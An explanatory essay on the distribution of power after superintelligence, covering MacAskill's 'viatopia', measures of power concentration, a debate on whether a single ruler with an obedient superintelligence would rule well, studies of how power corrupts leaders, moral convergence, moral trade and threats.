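# How power should be distributed in the long-run future

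## Who holds power, and how widely

The long-run distribution of power is a subject in political philosophy and the study of advanced artificial intelligence. It concerns who should decide how the future goes once machines can do most of the work people do now, including governing and fighting. Power here means the ability to determine what happens to people and resources, whether or not others agree. A power-holder is any person, group, state or AI system with an independent share of that ability.

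Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, split the subject into four questions in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The first is how widely people share power, from one actor to a global democracy or something wider still. The second is which beings have power, whether the members of one society, all humans, AI systems or future generations. The third is whether society makes its biggest decisions early or as late as possible. The fourth is whether it makes them by voting or markets, and which type of either. MacAskill put more weight on the questions than on his own answers, which he said change a lot over time.

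The prospect of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every kind of thinking, makes these old questions urgent. Rulers today need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with machines that fight, administer and produce would need them much less. The same technology could also make the arrangements of its first years very hard to change (lock-in).

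Ten or more years ago, many people who thought about superintelligence expected AI to go from below human level to far above it within weeks or days, taking the world by surprise. Whoever owned the first such system would then have ended up with nearly everything, leaving little choice about how to distribute power. MacAskill now thinks this is less likely. He told 80,000 Hours that Tom Davidson and other colleagues put the chance of a massive leap once AI automates AI research at 10% or 20%, and that their best guess is closer to five years of progress in one year. That is still very fast, but other states and companies can see it coming and act to stop a rival from pulling far ahead, so the distribution of power is partly open to choice.

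### Viatopia

Choosing how to distribute power requires some idea of what that distribution should achieve. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill proposes aiming for a halfway stage he calls viatopia. From there, society would be likely to reach a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the possible value, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares society to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know that higher ground would help them find out.

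The exact definition of a viatopia uses expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", which MacAskill places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100 and an empty world is worth 0. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40% chance of an empty world has an expected value of 60, so it is a viatopia. If the 40% chance were instead of a lasting tyranny as bad as the best outcome is good, worth −100, the expected value would be 20 and the society would not be a viatopia, although its chance of the best outcome would be the same.

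An "outcome" in this definition is the whole history of a society, including how it reached its final state. So people can use the concept even if they believe that a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything that follows, however kindly the dictator rules.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older attitudes. Utopians work out the ideal society and head for it. He objects that every generation has been confident about the ideal and that its descendants have found its errors obvious. A utopian with a superintelligence might give it one moral theory and hand over control, which would lock in today's errors. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers solve the most pressing problems one at a time, without a grand design. MacAskill has more sympathy for this, but thinks it gives no way to rank huge problems that arrive together, so it doesn't help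 governments decide whether to speed AI up to cure disease sooner or slow it down to gain security and wisdom first.

Wiblin pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a piecemeal reformer could treat an AI catastrophe as one more near-term problem. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate than a visible evil like poverty, and that the piecemeal approach would still not determine which matters more. That seems right, though a reformer willing to compare probabilities and stakes would overcome much of this difficulty.

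Wiblin also asked whether the idea was slightly vacuous, since everyone would like to be on track for a good future. MacAskill granted that it is a framework for organising thought. It leaves the question of how to distribute power almost entirely open. The Forethought essay's provisional list of a viatopia's features includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate, and the habit of reflecting on one's values, but it does not separately include a wide distribution of power. MacAskill favours a wide distribution, but he has to argue for it from its effects, and he acknowledges that many people who worry about human extinction argue from the same starting point to the opposite conclusion.

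### From one person to everyone

Power today is far from both total concentration and equal distribution. Rose Hadshar (2025) writes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. But she also writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men have a combined wealth of more than $1 trillion. Superintelligence could make power much more concentrated or much more widely shared.

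In the most concentrated case, a single person holds power. The Rest Is Politics' *Will AI Give China or the US Total Power?* (2026), a podcast episode with MacAskill as guest, considers a commander-in-chief who controls millions of autonomous weapons. If the weapons obey only that person, no general can block an order by refusing to pass it on.

A small group could also rule less openly. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, Americans still vote, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Most people accept this because they are getting rich. But a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

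One state could hold nearly all the world's power while its citizens share that power among themselves. The Rest Is Politics asks whether AI could give the United States or China 99% of the world's economic and military power. That state might still be a democracy for citizens who can vote, but everyone abroad would be ruled by a foreign government.

A few states might instead build superintelligence together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares a project run by the United States alone with one run by a coalition of, for example, five democracies. He argues that any one democracy might turn authoritarian during the transition, but that all five probably wouldn't do so together. Each also has an interest in writing the AI's rules so that it won't help anyone stage a coup.

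With a world electorate, every adult on Earth would have a vote on questions such as who may settle other star systems and on what terms. But each vote would still produce a single decision that binds everyone, and 51% of voters could overrule the other 49%.

Power is spread even more widely if each person controls a share outright. An agreement could, for example, divide those star systems among all living people and let them trade. One owner could keep a planet as wilderness and another could fill one with cities, without needing a majority's permission. In Robert Nozick's similar "meta-utopia", which the Forethought essay mentions as a possible viatopia, many communities each pursue their own ideal, people may leave any of them, and no community can impose its ideal on the rest.

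### Number, coordination and identity

These six cases differ in how many hold power, and it is tempting to read other differences off that number. A world with one agency at the top sounds like a dictatorship, and a world with many power-holders sounds both chaotic and humane. But the number of power-holders does not determine whether they can coordinate, that is, make and keep joint decisions. Nor does it determine who they are. (The absence of coordination is called fragmentation.)

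The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" helps distinguish how many people hold power from how coordinated they are. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic whose inhabitants or their elected representatives choose its goals, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can resist.

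Bostrom's definition covers even a world with no government. Suppose a moral code spreads that requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can detect and punish breaches, the rest have a selfish reason to join. If the code guides conduct closely enough to coordinate action across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. It could contain billions of independent agents, each pursuing their own aims within the code.

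Any singleton can, by Bostrom's definition, solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is why some people who fear catastrophe want one. An actual world government might lack this ability. One reader of *Singleton*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that weighs the benefits of world government against the risk of tyranny, objected that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Civil wars and secessions support this objection. Having only a few major powers does not guarantee coordination either, since two hostile superpowers can run an arms race that both would rather avoid.

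Who holds power is a separate question from how widely it is spread. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill asked what a good society would look like with humans and trillions of AI beings in it, and said that he had no clue. If eight billion humans and eight trillion AI systems had one vote each, power would be spread about a thousand times more widely than in a human electorate, but humans would have roughly 0.1% of it. Power would be spread that widely only if the AI systems were independent of one another. If they were copies with the same goal, they would in practice be a single power-holder with 99.9% of the vote.

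### Counting power-holders

A raw count treats a superpower and a village as equals. Political scientists met the same difficulty with parties in parliaments, and in the late 1970s Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised a measure to deal with it. As Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains, a value of 4.14 means that a party system is in effect as fragmented as one with 4.14 parties of equal size. For power-holders with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, adding up to 1, the effective number is

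N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two units of power, drawn at random, belong to the same holder. Feld and Grofman (2007) point out in *The Laakso–Taagepera Index in a Mean and Variance Framework* that this sum is also the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration. If five holders have 20% each, the effective number of holders is 5.

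If one holder has 50% of the power and fifty others have 1% each, the large share contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and the small ones contribute 50 × 0.01² = 0.005. The sum is 0.255, and 1 / 0.255 is about 3.9. On this measure, this world with 51 power-holders is about as concentrated as one with four equal holders.

The result depends on what the shares measure. If no country earns more than a quarter of world output, the effective number of countries by income must be at least four, because the sum of the squared shares cannot exceed the largest share. Counting by nuclear warheads or population would give a different number, and power has no agreed unit. Very different distributions can also have the same score. Trinity College Dublin notes that a value of 3.00 can come from three parties or from 23.

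A more serious fault is that shares reveal little about who can block whom. If one percentage point moves from a small holder to the large one in the example, the large holder has 51% and 49 others have 1% each. The effective number barely changes, from 3.9 to 3.8, but under majority rule the large holder can now do as it likes. *The Effective Number of Parties* (*Party Politics*, 2009) criticises the measure for giving unrealistically high scores in such cases.

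In *The effective number of relevant parties*, Dumont and Caulier (2005) keep the formula but replace each party's share of seats with its share of voting power. They list every winning coalition and count how often each party is indispensable, so that the coalition would lose without it. If one party has a majority, it is a "dictator", every other party is a "dummy" that is never indispensable, and the effective number is exactly 1.

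Their method also changes the result for the original example, in which one holder has 50% and fifty others have 1% each. If winning takes more than half, the large holder has a veto, because no coalition can win without it. It is indispensable in about a quadrillion combinations (2⁵⁰ − 1), while each small holder is indispensable in only one, its coalition with the large holder alone. The effective number is therefore almost exactly 1, compared with 3.9 by seat shares. The large holder still needs a partner, but any of the fifty will do, so none of them can ask for much. If the fifty could bind themselves to act as one, they would have a veto too, and the effective number would rise to 2. Measured by seat shares, the same pact would look like a concentration of power, with the effective number falling from 3.9 to 2, even though the weaker side would have gained by it.

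A small party can also have more power than its size suggests. In a parliament split 45, 45 and 10 among three parties, any two make a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as either of the others. Dumont and Caulier cite West Germany, where the small Free Democratic Party sat in most governments.

Neither version of the measure accounts for dependence. If a state has 1% of the world's resources but its power grid and army run on another state's AI, it does not have an independent share of power.

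Control of information is even harder to count. Eight billion people with one vote each have an effective number of eight billion. MacAskill expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers, including how to vote. He told 80,000 Hours that a handful of companies, and a few people within them, now determine how those advisers use their discretion. If most voters came to rely on one company's advisers, the effective number would still be eight billion, but the few employees who set the advisers' character could sway the result.

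## Whether a single ruler would choose well

If one person controlled a superintelligence that nobody else could match, that person would effectively hold all the power, and the future would follow their wishes. How well it went would depend on who gained that power, how it changed them, and what they came to value after years or centuries of reflection.

In August 2026 two LessWrong users published a debate about whether a single ruler would do well if a machine obeyed that person's orders. Seth Herd thinks the ruler probably would, while the pseudonymous cousin_it thinks the ruler would probably do badly. Each wrote a statement in private, and they then exchanged and revised their statements for about ten rounds over a month. They stopped when both were content with their own text, though they still disagreed. Both would prefer that nobody build such a machine, or that it act on human morality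 instead of one person's orders.

### The debate

According to cousin_it, history is the best guide, and subjects have usually fared worse under rulers whose power was more absolute and less accountable. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, so cousin_it blames the gap in power for the abuse. Leopold exploited the Congolese for rubber, but people would not necessarily be safe under a ruler who had machines for every task and no reason to exploit anyone. The early United States had no need of Native Americans either, and that did not protect them. A ruler rich enough to be generous might prefer to create new beings and provide for them instead of existing people. Even a ruler who wanted to help everyone could impose a religion or an ideology on people who had no means of refusing.

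In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) argues that "secure power purifies". He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together, but he blames the rulers' circumstances. Most monarchs risked death and torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power. He argues that a ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have nobody to fear and no need to take anything from anyone, since one instruction to the ASI could make every subject richer than a king. Herd thinks the vast majority of people are "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He expects this goodwill to prevail and grow over time in a ruler free of fear and greed.

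Herd also attributes much of the suffering under past dictators to bad information. A regional party chief in the Soviet Union promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. An honest superintelligence could have exposed the plan at once. Herd's longest historical example is late Russian serfdom, where he argues that nobles squeezed their serfs to make money and rarely out of sadism. He acknowledges that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so the example is weak evidence.

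Herd estimates that if one person gained control of a superintelligence and kept it for as long as they wanted, the chance of good to very good outcomes would be 90% to 99%, and the risk of a truly horrible ruler 1% to 10%. These figures are his own judgement rather than the result of a survey, a model or a count of past rulers, and he writes that all this is too uncertain to bet the future on. By a good outcome he means one that the people living in it, and the most thoughtful people alive today, would mostly approve of. This allows for some vanity in the ruler, and he imagines subjects celebrating a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for perhaps a thousand years. He recommends a single ruler only as the least bad option, because he thinks giving many people AI that can invent new weapons would be worse.

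One reader called the argument wishful thinking. Cruel rulers usually had some motive besides cruelty, such as profit or sex, but the reader objected that ordinary criminals do too, and that decent people don't hurt others even when they would gain from it. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose machines could produce everything. That is a fair answer about profit, but a ruler might still want things that only other people can give, such as obedience, sex or admiration.

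Another reader suggested that a dictator might want to control opinion, since many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that this was a concern. He thought the simplest way for a ruler to become popular would be to give people what they want, but acknowledged that the ruler could instead have the machine make everyone think highly of him.

### Who gets to the top

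Herd's argument relies on what most people are like, but the person who ends up ruling the world may be quite unlike them. One risk he lists is that competition for power tends to favour bad people and make them worse. But he thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average in temperament, partly because people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative. In reply to a commenter, he guessed that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic toward most others, but added that such people are overrepresented in positions of power.

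The chance of a sadistic ruler depends heavily on the size of that overrepresentation. If 1% of people are sadistic in this way, and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, the chance that the ruler is one of them is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%, which is close to the upper end of Herd's range. If each were thirty times as likely, the chance would be about 23%. The true multiple is unknown because nobody has ever held such a position.

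Seizing power selects for people who are willing to do it. Herd agrees that good people might decline to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. But he expects that they would change their minds if an AI told them that the future would go much worse if they held back. The same advice would work at least as well on a bad candidate, who would have fewer scruples to overcome.

A small group would reduce the danger from one bad ruler. If each of five rulers had an independent 10% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least three were horrible would be about 0.9%. Herd himself thinks that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. The calculation fails if one of the five chose the other four, because their chances of being horrible would no longer be independent.

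### How much depends on one ruler

Economists have measured how much a country's economic growth depends on its leader. This is hard because economic trouble often drives leaders from office, so a change in growth after they leave may have nothing to do with them. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and kept the 57 who died of natural causes or in accidents and for whom they had enough data. They excluded assassinations because an economic crisis might provoke one. For each leader, they compared average growth in the five years before the year of death with average growth in the five years after it.

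They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than it usually does in the same country. Their statistic J is the variance of the changes around deaths, divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, J would be about 1. For autocrats it was 1.62. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to the quality of the next, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises yearly growth by

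θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. θ is about 2.1 percentage points for autocrats and about 1.5 for all 57 leaders together. An extra 2.1 points is a large effect, because a country that grows at 4.1% a year instead of 2% is about 50% richer after twenty years than it would have been.

Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders, but with only 22 in their sample, they could have missed one. Among autocrats, they found a particularly strong effect in countries without political parties and none in countries with them. This suggests that a leader's personal qualities matter most when nobody can check the leader's power.

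*Do Leaders Matter?* doesn't show that unchecked rulers are usually bad. On average, growth barely changed after a leader's death, because improvements in some countries offset declines in others. A leader's time in office also didn't predict what happened to growth afterwards. If power steadily corrupted rulers, one might expect more improvement after the deaths of long-serving ones. The study is also little help in choosing a safe ruler. *Leader Value Added*, a later attempt to estimate each national leader's contribution to growth since 1950, explains that the 2005 result shows that leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular one.

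Of the study's findings, the one about constraints applies best to a ruler who cannot be removed, since that ruler would face neither parties nor a legislature. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a superintelligence could manage the economy well under an incompetent ruler, and growth is a poor measure of how kindly a ruler treats people. But the deaths that made the study possible also ended some disastrous policies, and a ruler whom technology kept alive indefinitely would never have a successor to change course. Growth in Mozambique averaged −7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who ran a one-party communist state. After he died, his successor moved toward free markets and multi-party democracy, and growth averaged 2.4%.

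### What power does to people

Growth figures can't separate the effects of power from the character of the people who seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues separated the two by assigning power at random. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and made 162 of them leaders, who decided how much money they and their followers would receive.

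By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. The researchers gave some leaders more power by adding a fourth option, in which the leader took an extra 150 points and the follower lost 180, and gave some leaders three followers instead of one. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader would choose an option that gave the leader more points but reduced the group's total.

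| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The most powerful leaders were therefore twice as likely to take from their followers as the least powerful. The design allows for other explanations, though. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by taking, so leaders may have responded to the bigger temptation. The followers' total loss also stayed at six points for every five the leader gained, so with three followers, each lost less for a given gain, which may have made taking easier to justify.

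In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues had 168 leaders make decisions over 15 rounds. Beforehand, they asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed taking from followers. They told the leaders this result, then increased some leaders' power in two stages. Honesty, measured with a personality test, predicted how leaders behaved at the start but did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

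These results challenge Herd's view that fear and rivalry made past rulers cruel. The student leaders had no rivals, and their anonymous followers could not punish or replace them, yet more power still led them to take more. However, the students stood to gain from taking, whereas Herd's ruler would already have everything. His prediction depends on both security and abundance, and the experiments tested only security. A game that pays about $16 also can't show what someone would do after a century of absolute rule.

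Whether abundance would help depends on why power corrupts. Mead et al. (2018) stress that not everyone misuses power, and suggest that narcissism may link power to corruption. They focus on the part of narcissism that involves feeling entitled to exploit others, and expect power to increase it most in people with high testosterone. If they are right, a ruler's wealth might not be enough to protect anyone, since people can feel entitled to worship as well as to money.

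Earlier experiments reviewed by Bendahan and colleagues found that powerful people tended to ignore advice, grow overconfident and pay less attention to other people's points of view. In many of these experiments, people only imagined having power or remembered a time when they had it, so the results are weaker evidence than those from experiments with real power and real money. But a tendency to ignore advice would be a particular problem for Herd's argument, because he expects the ruler to improve mainly through conversations with an honest and extremely capable adviser.

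### Whether the ruler would take advice

cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept such an adviser in the first place. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he writes, and he cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict how it uses the company's AI. A flattering machine could let a ruler drift into a private world in which other people came to seem less important or less real.

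Herd replies that a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter by accident, because it has to distinguish truth from fantasy to be so capable. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, and Herd thinks the kind of person who seizes power would see that as weakness. But he admits in a footnote that people tend to distance themselves from anyone who raises emotionally difficult questions, and that this may lead rulers to tell the superintelligence to be sycophantic.

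How well a ruler chose would also depend on the design of the AI they used. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which its owner can use to hit a nail or a person's head. He would prefer an AI that helps people reflect on their values without pushing one moral theory, but a ruler who wanted to avoid doubt would choose the obedient one. He also worried that AI systems could subtly reinforce the ethical views their users already have.

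One commenter thought that a ruler might never seek moral advice. People often examine their lives because something is wrong, and a ruler with endless pleasures would have little reason to. The commenter imagined giving absolute power to a three-year-old who faced challenges and matured intellectually only on request. Nobody would expect that child to become the best version of themselves. An adult has more to build on, but could first ask the machine for some other change to their mind and lose any wish to improve. An adviser might also lead the ruler toward Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology of its own invention as easily as toward Herd's values.

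Herd answered that a ruler wouldn't need to become wiser. A ruler who cared about people's wellbeing even slightly more than they wanted people to suffer could tell the machine to make everyone's life better and leave the details to it. That could be enough for a good future by ordinary standards. But "better" can mean many things, and the machine would need some way to choose among them.

### Where reflection leads

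If everyone who reflected carefully came to understand what makes a future good and wanted to bring it about, a dictatorship could turn out well whoever was in charge. The dictator might start with cruel or foolish ideas, but would abandon them and use absolute power to build a near-best future. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill think this is unlikely, though they found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed something like it.

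If a near-best future is a narrow target, even modest errors in a ruler's values could lose most of the possible value. The ruler would have to find the correct moral view and also want to do what is best, whatever that turned out to be. Someone who wants to help the poor, and would carry on unchanged after learning that something else mattered more, lacks that motive.

Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and freedom, and many policy disputes come from disagreements about facts, which a superintelligence could help resolve. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any desires. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's desires would consider that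 a poor result.

Some of today's agreement also comes from social pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on an absolute ruler.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart. If every step is random, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Similar moral views today are therefore weak evidence of agreement after much more reflection. But real reflection isn't wholly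 random, and good arguments might lead people to the same conclusions, so the comparison doesn't prove that they will diverge.

They argue that the pull might be too weak because moral theories have free parameters, which are questions that a theory leaves open and that people can settle differently without making a mistake in logic or fact. Herd expects most people who reflect to end up with "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", which values everyone's wellbeing and freedom while giving extra weight to one's own. But even two people who thought that only pleasure mattered would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People who hold other theories must also agree on how to trade one good against another. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give an intuition that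 conflicts with a simple principle.

Even a ruler who would probably get each question right could easily get at least one wrong. Suppose ten such questions remain, a wrong answer to any of them would lose most of the future's value, and the ruler has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the odds would be much better if a wider range of futures were near-best.

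The argument is strongest if there are no moral facts independent of what people value, since people with different starting points would then have little reason to reach the same answers. If such facts exist, a superintelligence might discover them and people might come to agree on them. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the truth would probably strike most people as alien, and that a ruler who learned it might not care. If believing a moral truth automatically made people want to act on it, a ruler who liked things as they were would have a reason not to find out. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong.

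Great wealth might make a ruler more generous. People usually gain less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, so even a weak wish to do good could direct most of a vast fortune. Herd similarly asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that some selfish desires may have no natural limit, such as a ruler's desire for ever more copies of himself or ever more shrines. They also point to billionaires, who give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion a year that their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return.

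Suppose a ruler spent 6% of the resources of the reachable universe on everyone else and the rest on shrines. Everyone could still be far richer than anyone is today, and Herd might well count the result as good. Measured against the best achievable future, it would be a failure, because 94% of the resources would be wasted. This difference in standards explains why Herd can put the chance of a future that most people would approve of under a single ruler at 90% to 99%, while MacAskill expects the future to achieve only 5% to 10% of its possible value if humanity survives. MacAskill's estimate also covers every way that humanity might distribute power, not just rule by one person.

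Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to reach the right values and trade with those who don't. Under a single ruler, the people with the right values would have nothing to trade unless one of them were the ruler.

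## Bargaining and threats between people with different values

People who disagree about what is good can still make deals that both sides think improve the world. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and she gives about $100 a year to the world's poor. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and he will become a vegetarian. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small sacrifice of giving up meat, and Victoria, at a modest price, roughly doubles what she does for animals.

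Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can trade in this way. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to the campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out. Both also support the charity Oxfam, so both would prefer to send it the $2,000. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. To each of them, the two political gifts together are then worth the same as a single $500 gift to their own side, so both should accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

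Each party compares a deal with what would happen without it. Victoria gains only if Paul would otherwise have gone on eating meat. She can ask to see what he eats, and they could both put money in escrow that they would lose by cheating. But nobody can check what Paul would have done without the deal, so Victoria has to trust him about that. Ord considers this need for "counterfactual trust" a big obstacle to moral trade. Shoppers rarely face it, because a greengrocer clearly wouldn't have given them the vegetables for free.

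### Dividing the galaxies

In their Forethought paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the same idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people want a familiar, common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have every other reachable galaxy. The majority would have all the room it wanted, and the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy of a vast number. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that each side might get 99.99% of what it would want if it controlled everything.

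The small group could make such a deal without being rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. In the same way, a minority could end up with most of the galaxies if nobody else cared much about them.

Several kinds of difference make deals like this worthwhile. Some people care most about what happens near them, while others don't mind where a happy life takes place. Some want benefits soon, for people alive now, and would give up a larger claim on the distant future to get them. Some want a safe outcome, while others would gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Groups may also want different natural resources, such as rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions to leave untouched.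 Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly have in mind bargaining before widespread space settlement, so the parties would be trading claims to places nobody has reached.

Trade can also stop harm that nobody wants for its own sake. Few people who eat meat want animals to suffer, for example. MacAskill thinks that if such deals were easier to make, people who care about animals could pay to end factory farming, though perhaps not all farming. A minority who cared about digital minds could also pay others to treat those minds well, if doing so were cheap.

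### When both sides want as much as possible

Deals are much harder between two groups whose values are linear in resources, meaning that each thinks twice as many galaxies would be twice as good. Suppose two groups of utilitarians each control half of all resources and disagree about which experiences are best. Swapping one galaxy for another gains them nothing. They need a hybrid good, which uses the same resources to satisfy both views. For example, if one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

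If two groups each see the other's favourite kind of life as worthless, splitting resources equally gives each group 50% of its ideal. Devoting all resources to hybrid lives is better for both if each thinks a hybrid life is more than 50% as good as its own favourite. If each thinks it is 90% as good, for example, both get 90% of their ideal. If each instead thinks the other's favourite is a tenth as good as its own, splitting gives each group 55%, so a hybrid has to be more than 55% as good. MacAskill guesses that hybrids would usually fall below the threshold, because he expects the very best lives to be far better than those that are slightly less good.

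People with similar values can therefore make worse trading partners than people with very different values. Two believers who each want the universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other, but either could make a good deal with an environmentalist.

Linear preferences are unusual today, but they may become common once people are rich enough to have satisfied every desire that can be satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with linear preferences. If all those people divided the distant galaxies equally and found no hybrid good, the altruists would get about 1% of the galaxies. This gives altruists a reason to bargain early. Many people today might trade a claim on distant galaxies for comfort and security, but once they were comfortable and secure, they might want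 the galaxies too.

### Why the number of power-holders matters

People with the right values can trade only if they have some power. Suppose a fraction p of people have those values, and n people, chosen independently and at random, hold power. The chance that at least one of them has the right values is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that any one holder lacks the right values is 1 − p, and the chance that all n holders lack them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one person in 1,000 has the right values, the results are as follows.

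| Independent power-holders | Chance that at least one has the right values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The average share of power held by people with the right values stays at 0.1% however many people hold power. A single ruler has a 0.1% chance of having the right values and controlling everything. Among 1,000 equal holders, an average of one will have the right values, with 0.1% of the resources. If that person can't trade and value is proportional to resources, the expected value is the same in both cases. But there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 has the right values. If that person could use trade to reach 90% of the best possible future, the expected value would be at least 0.63 × 90%, or about 57%. The argument for many power-holders therefore relies on how much someone with a small share can achieve through trade.

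It also assumes that the power-holders are independent and typical of everyone else. If 1,000 holders belonged to ten blocs, each with uniform views, the chance of representation would be about 1%. If seizing power favoured ruthless people, p would be lower among rulers than in the population. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one in a million, which is about 8,000 people today. A minority that small would have a 0.1% chance of being represented among 1,000 random power-holders.

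The most doubtful assumption is that a small minority can bargain at all. Its members need a secure share of resources, something others want, and permission to use what they buy, which a majority could refuse. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban even though a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority might similarly ban the blissful states that some utilitarians consider the best thing in the universe, and a minority that owned galaxies would then not be free to use them as it wanted.

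A minority that has only votes can sometimes trade them. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. They could then swap votes, helping Gore where the race was close while still giving Nader a vote toward the 5% he needed for federal funding. Ord also notes that a senator who holds the balance of power can support several government bills in exchange for the one policy the senator cares about most. But a majority already large enough to pass a ban doesn't need to trade for votes, so the minority's protection then depends on the voting rules.

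### How threats work

A threat is a commitment to do something another party finds bad unless that party gives something up. A fair trade starts from what each side would have done anyway, while a threat makes that starting point worse for the threatened party.

Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She commits to filling one of her galaxies with mistreated animals unless Bob gives her ten of his. If Bob thinks the mistreatment would be as bad as losing fifty galaxies, he does better to hand over the ten. But he is still ten galaxies worse off than if Alice had never existed, and she may spend them on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer and she wastes a galaxy. She would have no reason to carry it out once he had refused, so the threat works only if Bob believes that she has bound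 herself in advance.

Superintelligence could make such commitments easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that ironclad contracts will let strangers with different values trust each other, but the same technology could make Alice's threat believable. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his Forethought summary of their paper, MacAskill warns that groups could even modify themselves to ensure they would carry out their threats.

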